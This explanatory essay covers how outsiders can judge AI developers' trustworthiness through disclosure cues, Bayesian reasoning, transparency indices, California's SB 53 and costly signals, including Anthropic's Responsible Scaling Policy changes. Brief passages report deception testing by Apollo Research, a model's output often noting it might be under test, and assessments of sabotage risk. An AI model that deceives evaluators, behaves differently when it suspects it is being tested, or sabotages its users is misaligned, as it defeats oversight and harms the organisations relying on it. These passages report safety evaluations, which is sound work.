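An organisation can decide which evidence to make available, so a gap in the evidence can itself be a cue. If the dictation company reports accuracy for greetings, dates and place names but not for doses, the manager should wonder why. She shouldn't assume the worst, though, because a small company may lack the staff to prepare the figures, and some omissions protect patients.

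The company can also influence detection and utilisation without saying anything false. It can put "99% of words correct" in the headline and the dose errors in the appendix, and compare its new version with its own worst release instead of a competitor's product. It may then track which pages purchasing managers read and adjust the next report accordingly.

Trying the product won't fill these gaps, because the manager can test only the version they have. A dictation system may perform well this year because the testing department is careful, or because the update was easy and happened to introduce no errors.

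### How far one cue should change a judgement

The lens model describes judgements over many cases. To decide what a single cue is worth, an observer can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 50% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% probability is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

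odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the company is trustworthy, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is not.

Suppose the manager thinks a supplier is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy about testing. She checks whether its website has a safety page and whether it publishes a failure log, a public list of the errors it found in each version. In this invented market, 95% of trustworthy firms have a safety page, but so do 90% of untrustworthy ones. Finding a safety page multiplies her even odds by the likelihood ratio, 95/90 or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the supplier is trustworthy from 50% to about 51%. Among trustworthy firms, 60% publish a failure log, compared with 10% of untrustworthy firms. The likelihood ratio is 6, so finding a failure log would, on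 its own, raise the probability from 50% to about 86%.

| Cue | Trustworthy firms that show it | Untrustworthy firms that show it | Probability of trustworthiness if the cue is present | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety page** | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| **Failure log** | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

To judge what the safety page shows, the manager needs to know how common such pages are among both trustworthy and untrustworthy firms. Here, 95% of trustworthy firms have one, but so do 90% of untrustworthy firms, so finding one barely raises the odds that a firm is trustworthy. The page is still worth looking for, because only 5% of trustworthy firms lack one, compared with 10% of untrustworthy firms, so a missing page halves those odds. A cue that almost every firm displays is therefore useful mainly for identifying firms to avoid.

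The same calculation works for her trial of ten doses. Suppose a properly tested system gets 0.1% of doses wrong and a badly tested one gets 2% wrong. The good system would pass the trial 99% of the time and the bad one 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a pass would raise a 50% chance that the system was properly tested to 55%. Ten correct doses should reassure her slightly, but she is probably much more reassured than that.

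Her conclusion also depends on her starting odds. If only one firm in ten in this market is trustworthy, the odds that the supplier is trustworthy start at 1 to 9. A failure log raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, so the supplier is still more likely than not to be untrustworthy. The manager and the patients' representative could agree on how strong the log is as evidence and still disagree about the company, because he began with a lower opinion of the industry. Studying the log more closely won't resolve that disagreement.

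Several cues together can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they provide separate evidence. Suppose the company publishes a failure log and its chief executive also gives candid interviews about the failures. If the interviews also have a likelihood ratio of 6, and are independent of the log among both trustworthy and untrustworthy companies, the combined ratio is 36 and the probability that the company is trustworthy rises from 50% to 97%. But if one communications team produces both, and every company with a log also gives such interviews, the interviews add nothing and the probability stays at the 86% given by the log alone. Cues in the lens model are often correlated in this way, and someone who treats them as independent will become far too confident.

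Nobody has a table of these percentages. The rule is useful mainly because it prompts an observer to ask how often an untrustworthy company would show the same cue. She also has to ask this about a particular matter, since she may learn a lot about testing from a failure log and nothing about whether the company deletes recordings. The rule also doesn't set how high the probability must be before the hospital signs a contract.

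### Why good cues wear out

Untrustworthy companies have a reason to copy the failure log because it is informative. The manager gives a supplier a 31% chance of being trustworthy if it has no log and an 86% chance if it has one. An untrustworthy company can raise the manager's estimate by publishing a log, without improving its testing. A safety page would raise the estimate less, and most of these companies already have one.

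If the share of untrustworthy firms with a log grows from 10% to 30%, while the share of trustworthy firms with one stays at 60%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2. Finding a log then raises the manager's probability that the firm is trustworthy from 50% to only 67%. If 50% of untrustworthy firms have a log, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability is 55%. At 60%, the ratio is 1 and a log is no longer evidence of trustworthiness. The trustworthy firms' logs may be as honest and detailed as before, but outsiders can't distinguish them from the other firms' logs.

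Trustworthy firms will probably publish logs too, because once customers expect a log, a careful company without one looks suspicious. Both percentages rise towards 100%, and their ratio again approaches one. Observers then learn as little from the failure log as they now do from the safety page. The process stops early only if untrustworthy firms find the cue too expensive or too difficult to copy.

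A careless company can look trustworthy without lying. If its managers think an afternoon of testing is enough, they can publish an honest log of everything their staff found, and it will be short because people find few errors in an afternoon. A careful company's log will be longer, so a buyer who only counts errors will prefer the careless company. To avoid this, the buyer needs to know how thoroughly each company tested, which the log may not show.

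### What moves people's trust

The likelihood ratio describes how much a cue should change someone's mind, and experiments can show how much it actually does. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues investigated whether people need technical explanations of AI to trust it. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people can trust a complex system because they know about the institutions overseeing it, as air passengers do. Kroeger and colleagues use "social explainability" to mean explaining an AI system through the rules, values and organisations around it instead of its inner workings.

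The researchers first held four discussion sessions with 24 members of the public, who wanted to know, among other things, what data a system collects, how well it protects the data and who controls the system. They used these concerns to write explanations for online advertisements. A technical explanation listed the factors behind the choice of advertisement, with a percentage for each. The social explanations stated that a regulator had certified the system, that the system would store data for only 24 hours and use them for nothing else, or that the company valued privacy and would not pass data on. Some also mentioned the user's earlier searches, and the researchers classed these as combined explanations.

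For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 350 participants online in the UK. Each saw three advertisements with either technical or non-technical explanations, except for 40 who saw both sets. Participants then rated, from 0 to 5, how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it to make decisions. The researchers measured trust as the average of the two ratings.

Overall trust was low, at 2.32. The effect of the explanations depended on how participants rated their own digital skills. Technical explanations produced the highest trust among people who rated their skills excellent and the lowest among those who rated them satisfactory. Among people who rated their skills good, the type of explanation made little difference. Social explanations produced steadier trust across the three groups, and combined explanations did better than purely social ones. The interaction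 between skill and type of explanation was statistically strong, but the differences in trust were fairly small.

The details of these findings are uncertain. The technical explanations were longer, so less confident users may have disliked the effort of reading them rather than the content. Participants rated their own skills, and all of them were comfortable enough online to join a survey platform. Advertising is also a low-stakes use of AI, so hospital staff might respond differently to explanations of a medical product.

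The study also shows how people can trust a system more without judging it more accurately. Everyone saw the same untailored advertisements, and trust rose or fell with the wording while the system stayed the same. A company that sells its users' data could also publish a sentence about valuing privacy. Kroeger and colleagues warn that explanations can win the trust of people who would withhold it if they fully understood the system.

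An experiment to test whether explanations help people judge trustworthiness more accurately would need to include some systems or companies known to be sound and others known to be poor. Suppose an explanation raises average trust in both groups from 2 to 3. Participants are no better at telling the groups apart, and more of them may now rely on a poor system or company. The explanation would improve accuracy only if it widened the gap in trust between the two groups, which it could do even while lowering trust overall.

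### What users want to know

Users seem aware that feeling reassured is different from being able to check. In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 users of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about what they expect from a trustworthy one. They drew 68 criteria from the interviews and grouped them under 13 standards, then surveyed 379 people about which standards and criteria matter most.

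On a scale from 1 to 100, participants' ratings averaged 87 for privacy, 87 for safety, 86 for security, 76 for performance and 61 for sustainability, the lowest. When participants compared different kinds of transparency, 81% preferred information about how a provider handles data to information about the system itself. Many questions in the discussions that Kroeger and colleagues held also concerned data and oversight. Technical explanations of a system's outputs answer few of these questions.

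Some interview participants also doubted the cues that companies offer. One said that a login or an account could help but that it "just" increased their trust, because it gave them no way to confirm that the provider was protecting the data. Another said that no one could guarantee a promise to delete data, and wanted a certification label instead. The same person had trouble imagining what an audit of an AI system involves or what criteria it would use. Someone in that position may notice a cue such as "independently audited" without knowing how much weight to give it.

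Benk and colleagues use a distinction from economics to explain why some standards are harder to assess than others. People can check some qualities before using a product, such as its price, and discover others by using it, such as whether a dictation system understands a regional accent. Economists use the term "credence qualities" for those that people can't assess even after use. Benk and colleagues give fairness as an example, since one user can't easily tell whether a chatbot gives balanced views.

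They place anonymity among the standards that users can check in advance, because users can read the provider's policy. This is too optimistic when the company's conduct is in question. The policy shows what the company promises about recordings, but patients and most hospital staff can't verify, even afterwards, whether anyone deletes them, which makes deletion a credence quality. Much of what the survey's participants ranked highest is also a credence quality, so their own experience gives them little help in judging it.

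Benk and colleagues asked what people value but didn't test whether those values lead to accurate judgements. Surveys of public confidence in AI companies have the limitation that O'Neill found in polls of trust. They record people's judgements but not the lens model's criterion, which here is how trustworthy each company is. To estimate achievement, a pollster would need separate ratings of many named companies and an independent measure of that criterion.

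## What companies disclose and what outsiders can learn from it

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish a lot about their work. Much of it is long and technical, and the companies write nearly all of it themselves.

### Cards, frameworks and reports

A developer usually releases a system card along with a new model. The card describes how the company trained and tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that also covers models the company hasn't built yet. It lists dangers such as help with making biological weapons, sets the level of capability at which the company will take stronger precautions, and describes those precautions. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety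 Framework.

Some developers also publish risk reports, which use test results and safeguards to argue how much danger remains. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the organisations using it was very low but not negligible. Outsiders can check such an argument for weak steps. A framework gives them less to examine, because it consists mostly of promises.

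System cards from the same company can differ widely in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what OpenAI disclosed in different years about enforcing its usage rules. The GPT-4 card described human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. The later o3 card contained little beyond a remark that the model can refuse to use its image generator when a request may break the rules. Meta released Llama 4 without any technical report.

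### Sorting the claims in one system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, contains claims of very different kinds.

Readers can check some of the card's claims. The card gives scores on public tests such as Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Anyone with the skill and the money can run the same tasks on the released model. Anthropic also states in the card that its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, stays away from websites whose owners ask it to. Website owners can look for the crawler's visits in their own sites' logs, but they can't check other people's sites this way.

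Even when outsiders can reproduce a model's test score, the model may have done well because its training data contained the questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed this overlap. Outsiders can't easily investigate it themselves. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), companies in 2025 most often released models through an interface that limits what users can do with them, and rarely shared the training code.

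Only an expert with access can check other claims. Anthropic reports how often the model refused harmful requests and how it behaved in tests designed to catch it deceiving people. An expert could repeat this work with the unpublished test questions and the versions Anthropic tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, got brief access to early versions. According to the card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Publishing this inconclusive result counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, since leaving it out would have been easy.

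Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the rest. The card lists the kinds of data used in training, including data from users who agreed to it, but readers can't confirm that Anthropic left out everyone else's. They also have to trust Anthropic on a more important question, whether the model could automate AI research. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. An inspector could interview those 16 people, but a reader can't tell how freely they answered, knowing that their employer wanted to release the model. The card's most checkable claims are about the model's capabilities, and this judgement about its danger is harder to verify.

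Anthropic isn't unusual in this. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they studied published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and questions needed to repeat them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but none let outsiders reproduce it.

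### Why silence should be bad news

When a company leaves something out, outsiders have to decide what to infer from the omission. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave an argument for assuming the worst. Suppose a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, that it can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know all this. The best sellers will then disclose their quality to distinguish themselves. This makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so the best of those disclose too, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling.

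Suppose that AI companies have grades from 1 to 5 for the quality of their testing, with each grade equally likely, and that buyers pay a company its expected grade. If every company is silent, buyers pay 3, the average. Companies with grades 4 and 5 can get more by proving their grades, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent company has grade 1, 2 or 3, so they pay it 2. Companies with grade 3 then disclose, which lowers the payment for silence to 1.5, so companies with grade 2 disclose too. Buyers can then infer that any company still silent has grade 1.

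Now suppose that disclosure costs 0.8, perhaps for preparing the evidence. A company that discloses keeps its grade minus 0.8.

| Grades still silent | Payment for silence | If disclosure is free | If disclosure costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 5** | 3 | 4 and 5 disclose | 4 and 5 disclose, keeping 3.2 and 4.2 |
| **1 to 3** | 2 | 3 discloses | 3 discloses, keeping 2.2 |
| **1 and 2** | 1.5 | 2 discloses | 2 would keep only 1.2, so it stays silent |

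With the disclosure cost, unravelling stops early, and companies of grades 1 and 2 stay silent. Buyers can tell that a silent company is below grade 3, but not which of the two lower grades it is. The result also depends on what buyers believed at the start. If they had assumed that silence meant grade 1, they would pay only 1 for a silent company. A grade 2 company would then disclose, because it would keep 1.2 after the cost. Sceptical buyers can therefore get more information out of companies than trusting buyers can, even when the cost is the same.

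Real people may not be that sceptical. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player, the receiver, or say nothing. Senders couldn't lie. Receivers then guessed the number and earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

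Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. When senders revealed nothing, many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so those who hid low numbers mostly had good reason to. If buyers of AI paid 2.2 to a company that disclosed nothing, for instance, a grade 2 company would do better by staying silent even if disclosure were free.

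Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. The hospital's purchasing manager seldom gets such feedback. But she has more at stake than a player in a laboratory, and she can ask a supplier why its report lists no dose errors.

### Where AI companies depart from the model

Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds only if buyers can verify disclosures. If a grade 1 company can claim to be grade 5, buyers learn nothing from the claim, and the best companies can't distinguish themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. The paper argues that voluntary disclosures earn only limited trust because nobody verifies them. It advocates independent certification,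 but its diagnosis doesn't depend on that remedy.

An AI company also has many qualities, not the single grade in the model, and it can report only the flattering ones. Far more companies publish tests of capabilities than of risks, and Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to marketing. Selective reporting is harder to notice than silence. A manager who receives a 100-page report on a dictation system may not realise that it never mentions doses. She can infer something from the omission only if she knows what the company could have told her.

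Even when a buyer notices a gap in a company's disclosures, trade secrets may explain it. For 27 of the 100 items in Wan and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's entry was just a statement that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help attackers as well as competitors trying to work out its methods. If this is true, a company may be silent to protect something valuable, and buyers would be wrong to assume the worst.

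The excuse is also convenient, and outsiders can seldom test it. IBM disclosed everything Wan and colleagues asked about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none of it. The researchers fairly conclude that companies have a real choice about what to disclose. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, so it probably had less to lose by revealing how it built the model than companies with much more expensive ones. Security is a weaker excuse for saying nothing at all, since eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft.

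Lawyers may be the strongest opponents of disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where the system is weak. A risk that the company recorded but didn't fix can hurt it more in court than one it never acknowledged. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from revealing what they trained their models on.

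Legal exposure affects the model more seriously than a fixed cost does, because a company that tests thoroughly will find more weaknesses to document. Suppose legal exposure halves a disclosing company's grade. The best company would keep 2.5 by disclosing, less than the 3 that buyers pay when every company is silent. No company would then have a reason to disclose first, and buyers would learn nothing from a company's silence.

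### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' survey is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the third edition as the current one.

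The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and award one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

The team contacted 23 companies. Seven filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they reviewed. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

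The average final score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. These three mainly sell to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that neither company shared anything about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduces them.

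The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Much of the sharp fall since then may come from a harder test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. The set of companies also changed, and fewer companies cooperated. Those that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal things that the researchers would not have found.

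Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and some withheld information they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used in training. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The evidence for a decline at particular companies is stronger than the evidence for a 17-point fall across the industry.

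A high score doesn't show that a company is careful or that its model is safe. The researchers score whether a company has disclosed something, but don't inspect its records to check whether the disclosure is true. They sometimes award a point to a company that doesn't have the information, provided it admits this and names the supplier that does. A company gets as many points for publishing a list of changes to its model as for reporting the results of its risk tests. The dictation company could score well by honestly disclosing that its testing took an afternoon.

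The hospital's manager could still use the Index to see what other companies have disclosed, and ask her own supplier why it hasn't done the same.

### What the law makes companies publish

Governments have begun to require some disclosures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

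| | What large developers must publish | What goes only to authorities | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from using models inside the company | In force |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | A safety framework and information about new frontier models | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Enacted, not yet in effect |
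| **EU Code of Practice** | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents | Voluntary; the AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 |

Illinois now has such a law too. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of all three states cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

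SB 53 addresses two of the ways AI disclosure departs from Grossman and Milgrom's model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the state has to discover the lie first. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow, so readers at least know that something is missing.

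The law leaves other gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A dictation system that causes patients to get the wrong dose, one at a time, falls outside this definition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill, giving up safety and liability provisions, after the technology industry lobbied them.

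*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to verify it. So far, disclosure is further along than verification. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but these don't require developers to obtain an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In November the state proposed further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

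AI companies disclose less to the European public than to European officials. Wan and colleagues observe that the AI Act requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of the data used to train each model. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing the technical documentation they prepare under it. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta, had signed none of it.

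Keeping some reports confidential is reasonable, because a public description of a security flaw can help attackers, and companies may be franker in private. But confidentiality can leave the public with no grounds for trusting a developer, even when a regulator has good ones. California will publish information about incidents only in anonymous, combined form, which may show that the industry has a problem without identifying the companies involved.

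### Information that readers can use

More disclosure won't help a hospital manager who can't understand it. In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill raised this objection to accountability systems in general. Her example is the consent form that doctors must give patients before treatment, which contains so much detail that many patients can't follow it. They sign anyway, which protects the doctor from liability, but they might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest explanation.

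Long system cards can work like those forms. A company can say that it disclosed a weakness on page 140, but the manager has no practical way to weigh it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) also objects to who such information is for. She argues that institutions supposedly accountable to the public in practice answer to regulators, government departments and funders, using indicators chosen because they are easy to measure.

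Simplifying the information also removes detail that readers may need. O'Neill criticises school league tables that count exam passes as though every subject were equally hard. The Transparency Index similarly gives each of its 100 questions the same weight. The manager can quickly understand a score of 46, but she can't work out from it the one or two answers that matter to her patients.

O'Neill adds that reported trust in Britain fell during the decades when accountability requirements grew. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many other things changed in those years, and in 2002 she herself doubted whether people who told pollsters they had less trust actually behaved that way.

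One reply to her objection is that people can benefit from the documents without reading them. Most parents couldn't inspect a school, but they can use an inspector's report, and O'Neill accepts that accountability systems can help less expert people in this way. If one engineer finds a misleading comparison in a system card and explains it publicly, thousands of buyers benefit. Hiding things in an appendix also becomes riskier for a company when it knows that specialists and competitors will look there.

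This reply works for the parts of a system card that experts can check. But experts can't judge the answers of Anthropic's 16 employees any better than anyone else can, unless the company gives them inside access. The manager also needs a way to tell which experts to believe, and experts who write only for one another don't help her do this. O'Neill warns against treating the two audiences separately, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

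Companies could serve both with the same disclosure. The dictation company might tell hospitals that its latest version got four out of 2,000 doses wrong, and publish the system's notes and the recordings, with actors in place of patients. The manager would understand the claim, and any hospital pharmacist could check the notes against the recordings and count the errors.

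## Promises and costly signals

Outsiders have to rely on promises about a company's future conduct, and a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one. A hospital pharmacist, for example, can count the errors in a test that a dictation company has published, but has only the company's promises about tests it hasn't run yet.

### Why words alone tell outsiders little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can enforce it. "We will never rush a release" is an example. Careful and careless suppliers both gain if hospitals believe it, so both will say it, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem that people can't credibly reveal information only they have when others know they have a reason to misstate it.

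Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. Hospitals can mostly believe what the company says about which microphones suit its system, because clear recordings make its product look good. They have less reason to believe what it says about rushed releases, which may benefit the company but harm patients.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can convey what words can't. Employers can't observe how able job applicants are, but they can see who has a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree may be worth the effort only for the abler ones, even if it teaches them nothing useful. For AI companies, Spence's condition is:

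cost to a trustworthy firm < benefit of being believed < cost to an untrustworthy firm

The same logic applies to governments. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* gives the example of economic sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them, so only a government that cares a lot about the issue will use them.

Suppose the dictation company, here a careful one, and a careless rival can each add a clause to their contracts that obliges them to hold back every new version until it passes a published test of drug names and doses, and to pay heavy damages if they release one early. If hospitals believe a supplier is careful, they will bring it extra business worth $10 million. The careful firm's versions usually pass at the first attempt, so the clause costs it $4 million. The careless firm's versions keep failing, and the delays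 and repairs cost it $15 million. The careful firm would gain $6 million by adding the clause and the careless one would lose $5 million, so hospitals can tell them apart by their contracts.

Then a competitor starts releasing new versions every month, and even a short wait loses customers. The clause now costs the careful firm $12 million, $2 million more than it brings in. The firm is as careful as before but no longer signs, so hospitals can't tell it from its careless rival. Signing also stops distinguishing the firms if being believed becomes so valuable that both sign.

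| Situation | Careful firm | Careless firm | What hospitals can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 10, costs 4 and 15** | Gains 6 and signs | Would lose 5 and doesn't sign | A firm that signs is careful |
| **Competition raises the careful firm's cost to 12** | Would lose 2 and doesn't sign | Would lose at least 5 and doesn't sign | Nothing, because neither signs |
| **Benefit rises to 20, costs 4 and 15** | Gains 16 and signs | Gains 5 and signs | Nothing, because both sign |

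A large expense doesn't by itself show that a firm is careful. If a careful firm and a careless one could each win $10 million by giving $8 million to a patients' charity, both would donate, and hospitals couldn't tell them apart. The donation could distinguish them only if the careful firm gained more from being believed, for instance because it expected to keep its customers longer. Real firms also don't divide neatly into two groups, so even a good signal only changes how likely it is that a firm is careful.

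### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. They distinguish four kinds by when the sender incurs the losses.

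| Kind | When the sender pays | Example for AI from the report | What the dictation company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | When it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models | Sign the contract clause |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Investing heavily in testing facilities | Build a laboratory for testing doses |
| **Installment costs** | In the future | Continuing to verify AI systems | Pay for a weekly outside check on deletion |
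| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but it can recover them over time | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret | Redesign the system to flag doubtful doses, which may later win customers |

This typology leaves out how much more a signal would burden an untrustworthy sender than a trustworthy one. A testing laboratory costs a careless firm as much to build as it costs a careful firm, so it is a good signal only if it has little value to a firm that doesn't mean to use it. A public commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will notice a breach and punish it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

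Imbrie and colleagues compare two companies' release decisions. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks welcomed the card, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had rushed to catch up. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, but the release shaped the company's reputation more than the card did.

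Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. Imbrie and colleagues class the lost revenue as an installment cost and argue that it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, though she wrote the report as a CSET director.

Anthropic probably did lose something by holding Claude back. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the decision lost the company its lead in consumer AI. But the public couldn't see an unreleased chatbot, and had to learn about the sacrifice from Anthropic. Anthropic may also not have expected to lose so much, since few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. A sacrifice shows what a company is willing to give up only if the company knew roughly how much it would lose.

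The contrast between the two companies has since become less clear. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, and people discussing *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued over whether this broke an informal assurance that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". One person had reportedly heard this from Amodei, and others had got a similar impression from senior staff. Nobody could produce a quotation, though, and when nobody can establish what a company promised, breaking the promise does it little harm.

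### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a written promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped the safeguards that more dangerous models would need into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

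Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its safety commitments in some circumstances. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how those circumstances broadened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time.

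In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the language implying that it would pause. It still commits to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But it now treats security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it calls "nonbinding". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as every company is.

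Version 3.0 also changed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, a judgement based mainly on its survey of 16 employees. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to publish a case. By then it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same material.

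In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for giving up the old approach. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, American politics had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. Third, no single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

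Williams and Freund report two further arguments. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less responsible developers might take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. In the dictation example's terms, Anthropic was arguing that competition had raised the cost of a sincere promise from 4 to 12.

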